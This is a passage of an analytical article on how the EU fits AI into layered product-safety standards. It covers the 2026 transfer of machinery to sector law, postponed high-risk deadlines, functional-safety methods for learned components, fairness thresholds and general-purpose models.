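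DIGITALEUROPE replied that the obligations would stay and only the procedure would change. It argued that the Commission could fill the supposed gap by adding the requirements through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that is faster than amending twelve laws. Both sides had money at stake, since manufacturers would save on assessments and certifiers would lose work.

The association still planned to layer the standards. Once the requirements were in sector law, the Commission would request sector standards, and committees that know the products would adapt the general AI standards to those products. The Parliament also wanted to prevent the sector rules from going beyond the AI Act's requirements. That would be hard to reconcile with Gornet's hope for stricter ones, although a committee could still specify more precisely how to meet a requirement without adding to it.

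### What the EU decided in July 2026

Legislators accepted the move for machinery only. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, transfers the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. The other eleven laws, including those on medical devices, remain in Section A.

Manufacturers under those laws received smaller concessions. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where they may skip parts of the AI Act because their own product law protects people equally well or better. It must also, without undue delay, ask the European standards bodies for standards or other documents that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These must build on the harmonised standards for both laws. They could become the missing sector layer, but JTC 21 has to finish most of the general layer first.

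The regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements:

| High-risk AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as education and critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Section A | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The European Union attributes the delay to missing standards, late guidance and the late creation of national authorities, which together threatened to raise costs and disrupt the start of the rules. The Commission had first proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards and other support, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. If the standards are late again, the requirements will still apply, and providers will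 have to show compliance without a presumption of conformity.

### How the layers work for machinery now

For machinery, the change works in four steps:

1. The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Its general safety requirements then apply to machines with or without AI.
2. The Commission adds AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including its rules on data, logging, human oversight, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents.
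3. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that follows them gets a presumption of conformity with the machinery requirements for such systems.
4. This bridge closes once the Official Journal lists AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, or the Commission adopts its own specifications under it.

The maker of a driverless warehouse truck might use AI to detect people. If that AI counts as high-risk, the maker could follow the truck standard, ISO 3691-4, for braking and stability, and JTC 21's general standards for data, logging and robustness. The maker would then have detailed rules for the truck's mechanical hazards but only general ones for its AI. A machinery committee could later write AI requirements for many kinds of machine, as in a Type B standard, or the truck committee could add requirements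 for trucks to ISO 3691-4.

The interim arrangement doesn't cover much yet. The only harmonised AI standard with a reference in the Official Journal covers how a company manages quality rather than how well a camera detects a pedestrian. It is also unclear exactly when the arrangement ends. Read literally, the clause might end the role of the AI Act standards as soon as the first machinery standard on AI appears, even if that standard covers only one requirement. The Commission could avoid a gap by publishing the references to the machinery standards together.

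### The trade unions' objection

Officials of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) object that a standard cannot replace a law. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a forklift with AI emergency braking that fails to recognise a worker. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. A standard can specify what such a record should contain, but if the law doesn't require one, the manufacturer can ignore the standard, and there is no legal requirement that a presumption of conformity could apply to.

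Ståhl and Romani also argue that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's specific obligations, so safeguards will be unsettled until the delegated act applies. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, points out that the regulation does address AI, software and autonomous systems, and that its general safety requirements remain fully applicable. A manufacturer whose braking system fails to detect pedestrians therefore cannot escape responsibility just because the AI-specific rules are late. Still, a duty to make a machine safe is less specific than a duty to test training data or keep logs.

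The usual reply is that the EU has moved the requirements, not dropped them. The regulation supports this by requiring the Commission to keep a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP agrees that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, but adds that the effect depends on what the delegated act contains. The Commission will decide which requirements are "relevant" to machinery, so some could be lost. However, the final machinery clause does not include the Parliament's ceiling.

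Timing matters less than the unions suggest, at least before August 2028. The wait comes mostly from the general delay to the high-risk requirements, which would not have applied to machinery until then even if it had stayed in Section A. The transfer creates a different danger, because the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery as a fallback if the Commission misses the deadline. The forklift's manufacturer would then have no AI-specific legal duty to meet the requirements JTC 21's standards describe, even if those standards were already available.

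## Where the machinery model fits AI and where it does not

Even if the Commission adds AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation on time, the layered model will help only if each layer can do for AI what it does for machines, which is doubtful for all three. The middle layer turns a level of risk into a required reliability, and this may not work for learned systems. Standards committees may have no authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. An AI model with no fixed use has no obvious place among product standards.

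### A middle layer for learned systems

IEC 61508 is a general standard on functional safety for electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describes it as applicable to every industry and based on the probability of failure. It does broadly what ISO 13849-1 does for machinery with its performance levels:

1. The engineer assesses the risk if a safety function fails.
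2. That risk determines one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs.
3. The SIL sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures. For functions that work continuously or very often, this is one in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and one in 100 million at SIL 4.
4. The SIL also determines which design and test methods the engineer should use.

Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure, and duplicating parts makes a system less likely to fail. Software fails when an input triggers a design error, so two copies of the same program fail together. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies on a careful development process. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains that engineers can split conventional software into simple components and check each one against its requirements. They can't do this with most machine learning systems, so they have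 to rely on testing.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, examines the problem in detail. India adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Several of the difficulties it lists would affect a warehouse truck that uses a camera and a learned model to detect people:

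- The training data take the place of a written specification, so nobody can trace a missed pedestrian to one faulty requirement.
- Safeguards interfere with each other. If the developer adds pictures of crouching workers, the model may get worse at recognising people who carry boxes.
- Conventional tests follow the structure of the program, but the structure of a learned model doesn't correspond to the structure of the task.
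- The warehouse changes after training, for example when staff get new uniforms, and the model's performance may drift.

Testing can only partly make up for this. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the evidence needed for SIL 4 at 300 million hours without a failure. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), so T has to be about 3/λ to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ. SIL 4 requires a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, which gives the 300 million hours. Running day and night, one truck would need about 34,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need more than three years.

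Lower performance levels are more realistic. Performance level d, which the industrial robot standard requires for Class II robots, allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 trucks could collect the necessary three million hours in about four months. But those hours would count only if people were often in the trucks' path, because driving down an empty aisle tests very little, and if the maker left the model unchanged, because a retrained model may behave differently.

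### What TR 5469 and its successor offer

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against AI in safety-critical systems, according to Pouget and Zuhdi. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* interprets the rule as applying only to AI that corrects faults in a control system. Either way, the standard gives engineers no method for a learned model that detects people.

TR 5469 sorts AI components into three classes by how far existing methods can show they are safe. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes, according to a scope clause on the website of BSI, the British standards body.

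| Class | Can engineers show that the component is safe? | Draft IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | Applies |
| II | Only with additional methods | Applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No known set of methods is sufficient | Not included |

A single system can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while TR 5469 expects a deep learning model to be Class II or III.

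The report also classifies AI by its relation to the safety system. Usage level A covers AI inside the safety system, such as a model that decides when the truck must stop. Level B covers AI that engineers use only to develop the system. Level C covers AI that affects safety indirectly, such as a route planner that changes how often the truck meets pedestrians. At level D, the AI is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety system, as with software that only counts pallets. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning while in use.

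For Class II, TR 5469 recommends linking the data to the hazard analysis. The truck's developer would check that the data cover every dangerous situation in the analysis and that the test data include all reasonable variations of each. The developer would also check that the test data are large and diverse enough and that the results stay stable when the input changes slightly. This gives the developer a usable method, but no rule for converting the results into a SIL. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it also contains no requirements.

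ISO/IEC TS 22440 is supposed to supply the requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. BSI reports that experts in AI and in functional safety are drafting it together. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. Engineers are to use it alongside existing functional safety standards, so the required SIL or performance level would presumably still come from those.

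ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (TS 22440-3) was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. The new IEC 61508 may be further along, since IEC scheduled the final vote on its seventh part to close on 13 November. The new standard could therefore refer engineers to a specification they can't yet use. Even when finished, TS 22440 will be a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when too much is uncertain for a full standard.

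### Certifying the monitor instead

Engineers may not need a reliability figure for the AI itself if something simpler can catch its mistakes. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) compares five ways to fit learned components into functional safety standards. Four are meant to make the component more trustworthy, for example through redundancy or a record of safe use. Only the fifth, a separate safety monitor, provides assurance for the whole system.

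*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the idea to cars. Its monitor detects when the AI has failed without warning and puts the car into a safe state. Engineers can then use the monitor as the basis for their safety case under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a similar design for factories, which the German research institute developed for Hitachi so that industrial robots can safely use AI-based controllers.

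This is the best reply to the sceptics, and it works well for the warehouse truck, because a conventional scanner can detect an obstacle without recognising it as a person, and the truck can usually stop safely. It works less well where stopping is itself dangerous, as on a motorway, or where only AI can recognise the danger. A monitor that relies on AI to recognise a pedestrian has the same problem as the system it monitors.

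Cars may get numerical targets for AI before machinery does. ISO/PAS 8800 already addresses AI safety in cars. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO 26262 and to ISO 21448, which covers limitations of complex sensors. In September 2026, Chinese state media reported a new international project, led jointly by Chinese and US experts, to add measurable requirements. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, 王 (2026) quotes Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, who gives a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving. The drafters would divide this limit among the AI subsystems.

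That limit is ten times looser than the upper limit for SIL 1, although an "incident" is not necessarily a dangerous failure. The project shows that a sector committee can choose a target without waiting for a general one. The committee would still need a way to show that each subsystem meets its share of the target.

Whether AI can have a full middle layer depends on evidence that doesn't exist yet. Once TS 22440 is available, independent assessors could apply it to the same component and compare the levels they assign. Manufacturers could then check those levels against failures in the field. If the assessors disagreed widely, or failures were much more common than the levels allow, the middle layer would work only for monitors and other conventional safeguards.

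### Harm to fundamental rights

Functional safety is little help to a company that makes hiring software. A biased ranking injures nobody physically and damages no property, so it falls outside the scope of IEC Guide 104 as well. Tolerable risk is also harder to define for rights. When a machinery committee sets a safety distance, it decides how much risk of injury is acceptable. It is much less clear that a committee of mostly industry experts should decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

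Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that a standard should not settle whether a system violates someone's rights, because the answer depends too much on context and a judge has to decide. They also point out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

Part of their evidence is that fairness measures conflict. COMPAS, a US program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, penalised African Americans by one measure but was fair by another. Developers often can't satisfy several measures at once. Even a single measure can hide a problem. If a face recognition system wrongly rejects 1% of the people in three groups and 9% of those in a fourth, its average across the groups is 3%, the same as for a system that wrongly rejects 3% of every group.

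Gornet and Maxwell conclude that standards may define fairness measures and explain how to calculate them, but should not choose one for a particular use or set a passing score. A passing score would amount to a permitted level of discrimination, and companies could use it to claim that their systems were "fair enough".

Pouget and Zuhdi describe how manufacturers in established sectors rate the severity of harm, for instance from temporary discomfort to death, and combine it with likelihood in a matrix to decide which risks need action. No comparable scale exists for the fifty rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Pouget and Zuhdi want somebody to develop one. Experts at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority, and consumer and civil rights groups agreed that the decision belonged in the democratic process.

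One proposed solution is for the Commission to set severity levels and, with representatives of civil society, acceptance thresholds. For example, it could require further investigation when a system that evaluates job performance gives protected groups scores that consistently differ by 20%. The threshold for access to medical services might be much lower.

The two positions are compatible where a threshold only triggers an investigation, because a judge can still decide whether the difference is lawful. They conflict over acceptance thresholds, which would let a provider treat the question as settled.

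JTC 21 has not supplied the missing numbers, since its draft risk management standard leaves providers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Act gives the committee little basis for setting them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the Act's provisions on high-risk systems into 87 requirements and finds that only 27 directly address risks specific to AI. All 18 requirements on risk management prescribe a process. The classification is somewhat uncertain, since the four people who made it worked at the same institution and agreed least about which requirements address AI risks.

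One possible reply to Gornet and Maxwell is that product safety has never been purely technical. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to society's values, and a freezer warehouse needs a different risk assessment from an ordinary one. Courts also judge whether products are defective. Committees that already make value judgements about crushing injuries could perhaps make them about unequal treatment too.

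The machinery model fits AI less well when the harm is discrimination. A crushed foot is an injury whatever caused it, but a difference in hiring rates may be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason. A lifting test that excludes more women than men might be justified for a warehouse job but would be hard to defend for an office job. A committee can measure the difference in both cases, but it can't tell from that measurement alone whether anybody's rights were violated.

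The objection therefore applies more to Type C standards than to Types A and B. Type A and Type B standards consist largely of methods, and committees could write common definitions, tests and reporting rules for rights in the same way. Machinery committees use Type C standards, however, to record their decisions about which measures make a known risk acceptable. A standard for hiring software could require providers to report several fairness measures side by side, but lawmakers, regulators or courts would have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. One route is the AI Act, which lets the Commission adopt its own specifications where harmonised standards don't adequately address fundamental rights.

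Court cases would provide the best test. The Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since 2016, as Gornet and Maxwell note, so judges may eventually hear a case against a provider that followed a standard on bias and still discriminated. If that happened often, it would support Gornet and Maxwell's view that compliance is weak evidence that rights are respected. If courts instead found the standard's measurements useful as evidence, that would strengthen the argument for investigation thresholds like those Pouget and Zuhdi suggest.

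### General-purpose models

Machine designers start from a known use, but developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, do not. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model whose original task was to predict the next word in a text. A company could use such a model to give medical advice or run job interviews, and the model would have to meet different requirements in each case.

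When assessors have no particular use in mind, they tend to concentrate on generic risks, such as hate speech or the disclosure of personal data from the training set. These risks matter in many products, but a hospital can't learn from such an assessment whether the model gives safe advice about drug doses.

Regulators have relied heavily on AI-based medical devices having a narrow purpose. Pouget and Zuhdi report that 240 such devices received the EU's CE marking between 2015 and March 2020, more than half of them for radiology, although no standards covered AI in medical devices. Most of the devices had one limited task and a well-defined set of training data, so regulators could understand them well enough to judge them. That would be much harder with a device built on a general-purpose model.

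An AI model that many products share has no obvious place in the three layers. It is too specific for a Type A standard. Type B standards also cover things that many products share, but each deals with a single hazard or a safeguard, and the model is neither. Type C standards cover particular products, and companies do sell the model as a product, but the writers of a Type C standard would need to know what it will be used for.

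One option is to treat the AI model as a component and write a Type B standard for building it into products. Pouget and Zuhdi don't use the letters, so this is an inference from the machinery system, but several of their recommendations support it. They want model developers to disclose information about training data, possible biases and performance limits, and they want criteria that help companies building on a model to evaluate it. Their closest precedent is IEC 62304, a standard for medical device software. It requires manufacturers to assess any off-the-shelf software they include, and to add their own controls, risk analysis and tests when the supplier's documentation is inadequate.

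Under this approach, a company building an interview tool would receive standard documentation from the model's developer and test the model on interviews. It would then assess the risks of the finished tool, using a sector standard if one existed. The same documentation could serve a hospital supplier, which would run different tests. The Type B standard would cover the documentation passed from developer to company, and leave testing for the intended use to the company, which knows that use.

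Type B2 standards cover shared machinery components such as interlocks. An interlock has one function and a limited number of ways to fail, while a general-purpose model may give very different answers to similar questions. Its developer may also update it after a company using it has finished testing. Functional safety standards typically assume that a company controls its system's data, design and evaluation, but a company that rents access to someone else's model controls little of this. For now, such a model would probably be Class III under TR 5469 if it performed a safety function itself.

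A component standard would also miss risks that come from the model rather than from any one product. If a model can help people attack computer networks, the maker of an interview tool built on it can't do much about that. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that pose systemic risks. By October 2026 the Commission had requested no standards for general-purpose models and pointed to its Code of Practice instead.

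Part of the Code deals with how model developers organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a commitment that requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These duties apply whatever the model is used for, so in this respect the Code resembles a general standard on company management more than a product standard.

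The Code could cover the developer's systemic risks, while a component standard covers what other companies need to know. Several companies could test whether this is enough by each using the same model documentation to assess a different product. The component approach would be workable if they could identify the important risks and choose suitable tests. If they kept needing access to the training data or the model's internals, the developer would have to take on more of the product's safety assessment.
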